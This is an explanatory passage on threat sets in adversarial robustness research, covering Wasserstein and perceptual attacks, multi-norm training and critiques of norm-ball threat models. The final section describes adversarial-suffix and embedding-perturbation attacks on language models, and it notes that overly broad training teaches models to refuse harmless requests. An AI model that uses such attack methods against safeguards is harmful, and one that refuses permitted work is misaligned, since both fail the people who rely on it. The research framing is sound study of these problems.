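Robustness to ℓ∞ changes did not carry over to rotations and translations. An MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept only 1.2% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and translations, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined both kinds of change in one attack, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each alone.

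### Wasserstein balls

Rotations and shifts are a narrow family. A Wasserstein ball around an image covers many small movements by treating brightness as mass that the adversary may move. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each amount of brightness moved is multiplied by the distance it travels. The method first scales the image so that its pixel values sum to 1. This adversary has a separate budget for each image, whereas the adversary in distributionally robust training moves the whole data distribution.

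Wasserstein distance and the ℓ∞ norm can rank the same two image changes in opposite orders. For example, a row of 32 pixels might have a total brightness of 1, all in the leftmost pixel. Moving all of it one place to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Moving a tenth of it 20 places gives a Wasserstein distance of 2 but an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.1.

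PGD's projection step takes a lot of computation for a Wasserstein ball because it has to choose how much brightness to move from every pixel to every other pixel, which means about a million unknowns for each colour channel of a 32 × 32 image. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) solve an approximate version. They add an entropy term that lets them write the best plan for moving brightness in terms of a few numbers per pixel, which they update in turn, and they allow movement only between nearby pixels.

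Wong and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks within a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, which is large enough to move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on clean images. A network with certified ℓ∞ training dropped only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over, although its clean accuracy was already low. Wong and colleagues also found that the certification methods for norm balls give no useful bounds for the Wasserstein ball.

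The 76% is probably too high. The approximate projection always returns a point inside the ball, so every adversarial example it produces is valid. But *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measured the exact distances of projected points, found them much smaller than the radius allowed, and concluded that the attack is substantially weaker than it could be. A set that resembles natural distortions more closely is of limited use if researchers can't find its worst member.

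### Perceptual distances

Another approach measures the size of a change with a neural network. In a 2021 paper, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi defined the threat set as all images whose internal activations in a trained network lie within a fixed distance of the original image's activations. Such distances match people's judgements of similarity better than norms of pixel values do.

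This ball has no simple shape in pixel space, so no formula gives the projection onto it. An attack can instead subtract a penalty from the loss for exceeding the allowed distance, or use a numerical search to return to the boundary. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that training against these attacks also protected networks from several kinds of perturbation not used in training, including ℓ∞, ℓ2 and spatial ones.

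The theorem about aligned distances applies here too. A learned distance can be better than a pixel norm, but it can't match human judgement everywhere unless the network behind it already solves the task. That network may be insensitive to some changes that people see, in which case the threat set contains images with the wrong label.

### Unions of balls

A trainer who can't decide between several threat sets can use their union, which lets the adversary pick a change from any of them. The worst-case loss over the union is the largest of the worst-case losses over the separate sets, so with exact attacks, one could attack each set separately and train on the result with the highest loss.

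In practice the separate attacks are inexact, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current perturbation, MSD takes one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step, projects each result onto the corresponding ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss, so if one kind of step makes no progress, another may.

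The paper tested it on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 and an 18-layer network. The last column counts an image as correct only if it withstands all the attacks:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Strongest of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks, losses added | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
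| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training on the ℓ∞ ball alone, MSD lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks, but gained more than 31 points against the union. On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell much further, from 90.3% to 62.7%, while accuracy against the union rose from 3.7% to 58.4%. Networks that kept many of the thresholding filters typical of ℓ∞ training on MNIST were vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that don't use gradients.

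Part of the accuracy lost by training on a union comes from imperfect optimization rather than from the union itself. Training on the strongest of the three separate attacks has the same objective as MSD, but its accuracy against the union was 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 16 points lower on MNIST. It was also hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried gave more than 40% accuracy against the union, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. A union also covers only the sets that the trainer chose to include, so the trainer must still decide which changes to allow.

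### Attackers outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues question whether small perturbations matter for security at all. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed, well over fifty, gives the attacker a random image from the data and allows a change of norm at most ε. They compared this game with situations in which someone has a reason to fool a classifier:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
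|---|---|
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| A plausible appearance | Disguising a face from a camera while guards watch |
| A message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Indistinguishability from a given input | None found |

Someone streaming a pirated match can crop the picture or add a border without bothering viewers, so they have no reason to stay inside a small ball around the original. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The usual example, a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car, is also weak, because knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

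Gilmer and colleagues showed how much a norm ball leaves out by attacking the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that exceed the norm limit but keep the digit readable. Altering only background pixels reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle required no knowledge of the network and fooled it after a median of six tries. Neither result contradicts the network's claimed robustness, because the changes lie outside the ball.

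They also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. The wide CIFAR-10 network made errors on 4.8% of clean images after ordinary training and 12.7% after PGD training, so the attacker would need about 21 tries on average against the first and 8 against the second. Under the 20-step attack, the ordinary network was 3.5% accurate and the PGD-trained network 45.8%. PGD training therefore lowers the total error only if attackers who stay within the budget supply more than about 16% of all inputs. Goodfellow partly disagrees with his co-authors here. He argues that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how common errors are, and FGSM finds errors in undefended networks almost every time.

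Later evidence from deployed systems mostly supports the critics. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022, from case studies that included phishing websites, that real attackers tend to use simple tricks and don't compute gradients. But small changes to images can still mislead commercial vision-language models, so attacks inside a small ball can also work outside the laboratory.

The best argument for the norm ball is that researchers can check claims about it. The 2018 audit could refute published defences because each had stated a threat set and a budget, and the attacks stayed within them. A threat set of "any change that keeps the content" is closer to what a pirate does, but two researchers may disagree about whether a given change qualifies, and a defender can always dismiss a successful attack as unfair. Gilmer and colleagues accept that measurable rules helped the field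 grow, but reply that the solutions found so far mainly optimize the metric and don't carry over to other attacks. They add that the metric is NP-hard to compute, which has led to repeated cycles of claims and refutations.

A norm ball is better suited to rejecting defences than to certifying that a system is secure. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a model that fails inside a small ball also fails against this stronger attacker, provided that the small changes preserve the label. But a model that withstands every change inside the ball may still fail against changes outside it.

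### Balls in embeddings and activations

Language models complicate the choice further because text is discrete. An attacker who appends 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ options, and can't change a token by a small amount. Searching these options in every training step is slow. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and later layers compute further lists, called activations. Several recent training methods therefore let the adversary add a change of bounded norm to the embeddings or activations of a harmful request, and train the model to refuse anyway. PGD then works as it does for images.

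A ball in embedding or activation space is easy to search, but it is hard to say which prompts it contains. In embedding space, if the radius is smaller than the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour, the ball around a prompt contains no other prompt of the same length. If the radius is larger, nearly all the points in the ball still correspond to no text. A rewritten or longer prompt, which is what an attacker would send, may lie far outside the ball. In activation space, running the model on a prompt shows whether it lands in the ball, but nobody can list all the prompts that do. Adversarial changes to kernel features raise a similar problem, since a bound may be valid but cover mostly points that no input produces.

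A change of 8 out of 255 in a pixel value means the same for every network, but a radius on changes to a layer's outputs has no fixed meaning. If the outputs double and the next layer's weights halve, the model computes the same function, but a change of norm 1 is now half as large relative to the outputs. Unless a normalization step fixes the scale, training can lower the worst-case loss by scaling up the outputs, without making the model any safer. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen in 2014 when they perturbed units with unbounded outputs.

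People can't inspect a perturbed activation and tell whether the right answer has changed. Suppose the adversary moves the embeddings of a request for a poison recipe towards those of a request for a cake recipe. At some point the model ought to stop refusing, but nobody can read the points in between to find where. If the ball of allowed perturbations extends past that point, training teaches the model to refuse harmless requests, just as too large a ball in digit classification teaches a model to label a 5 as a 3.

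Researchers have to judge a threat set of continuous changes to a language model's embeddings by training on it, then attacking the model with real prompts and counting how many harmless requests it refuses. In 2025, Csaba Dékány and colleagues argued that training on continuous changes alone misses some weaknesses that text attacks exploit, so they trained on both kinds of attack.
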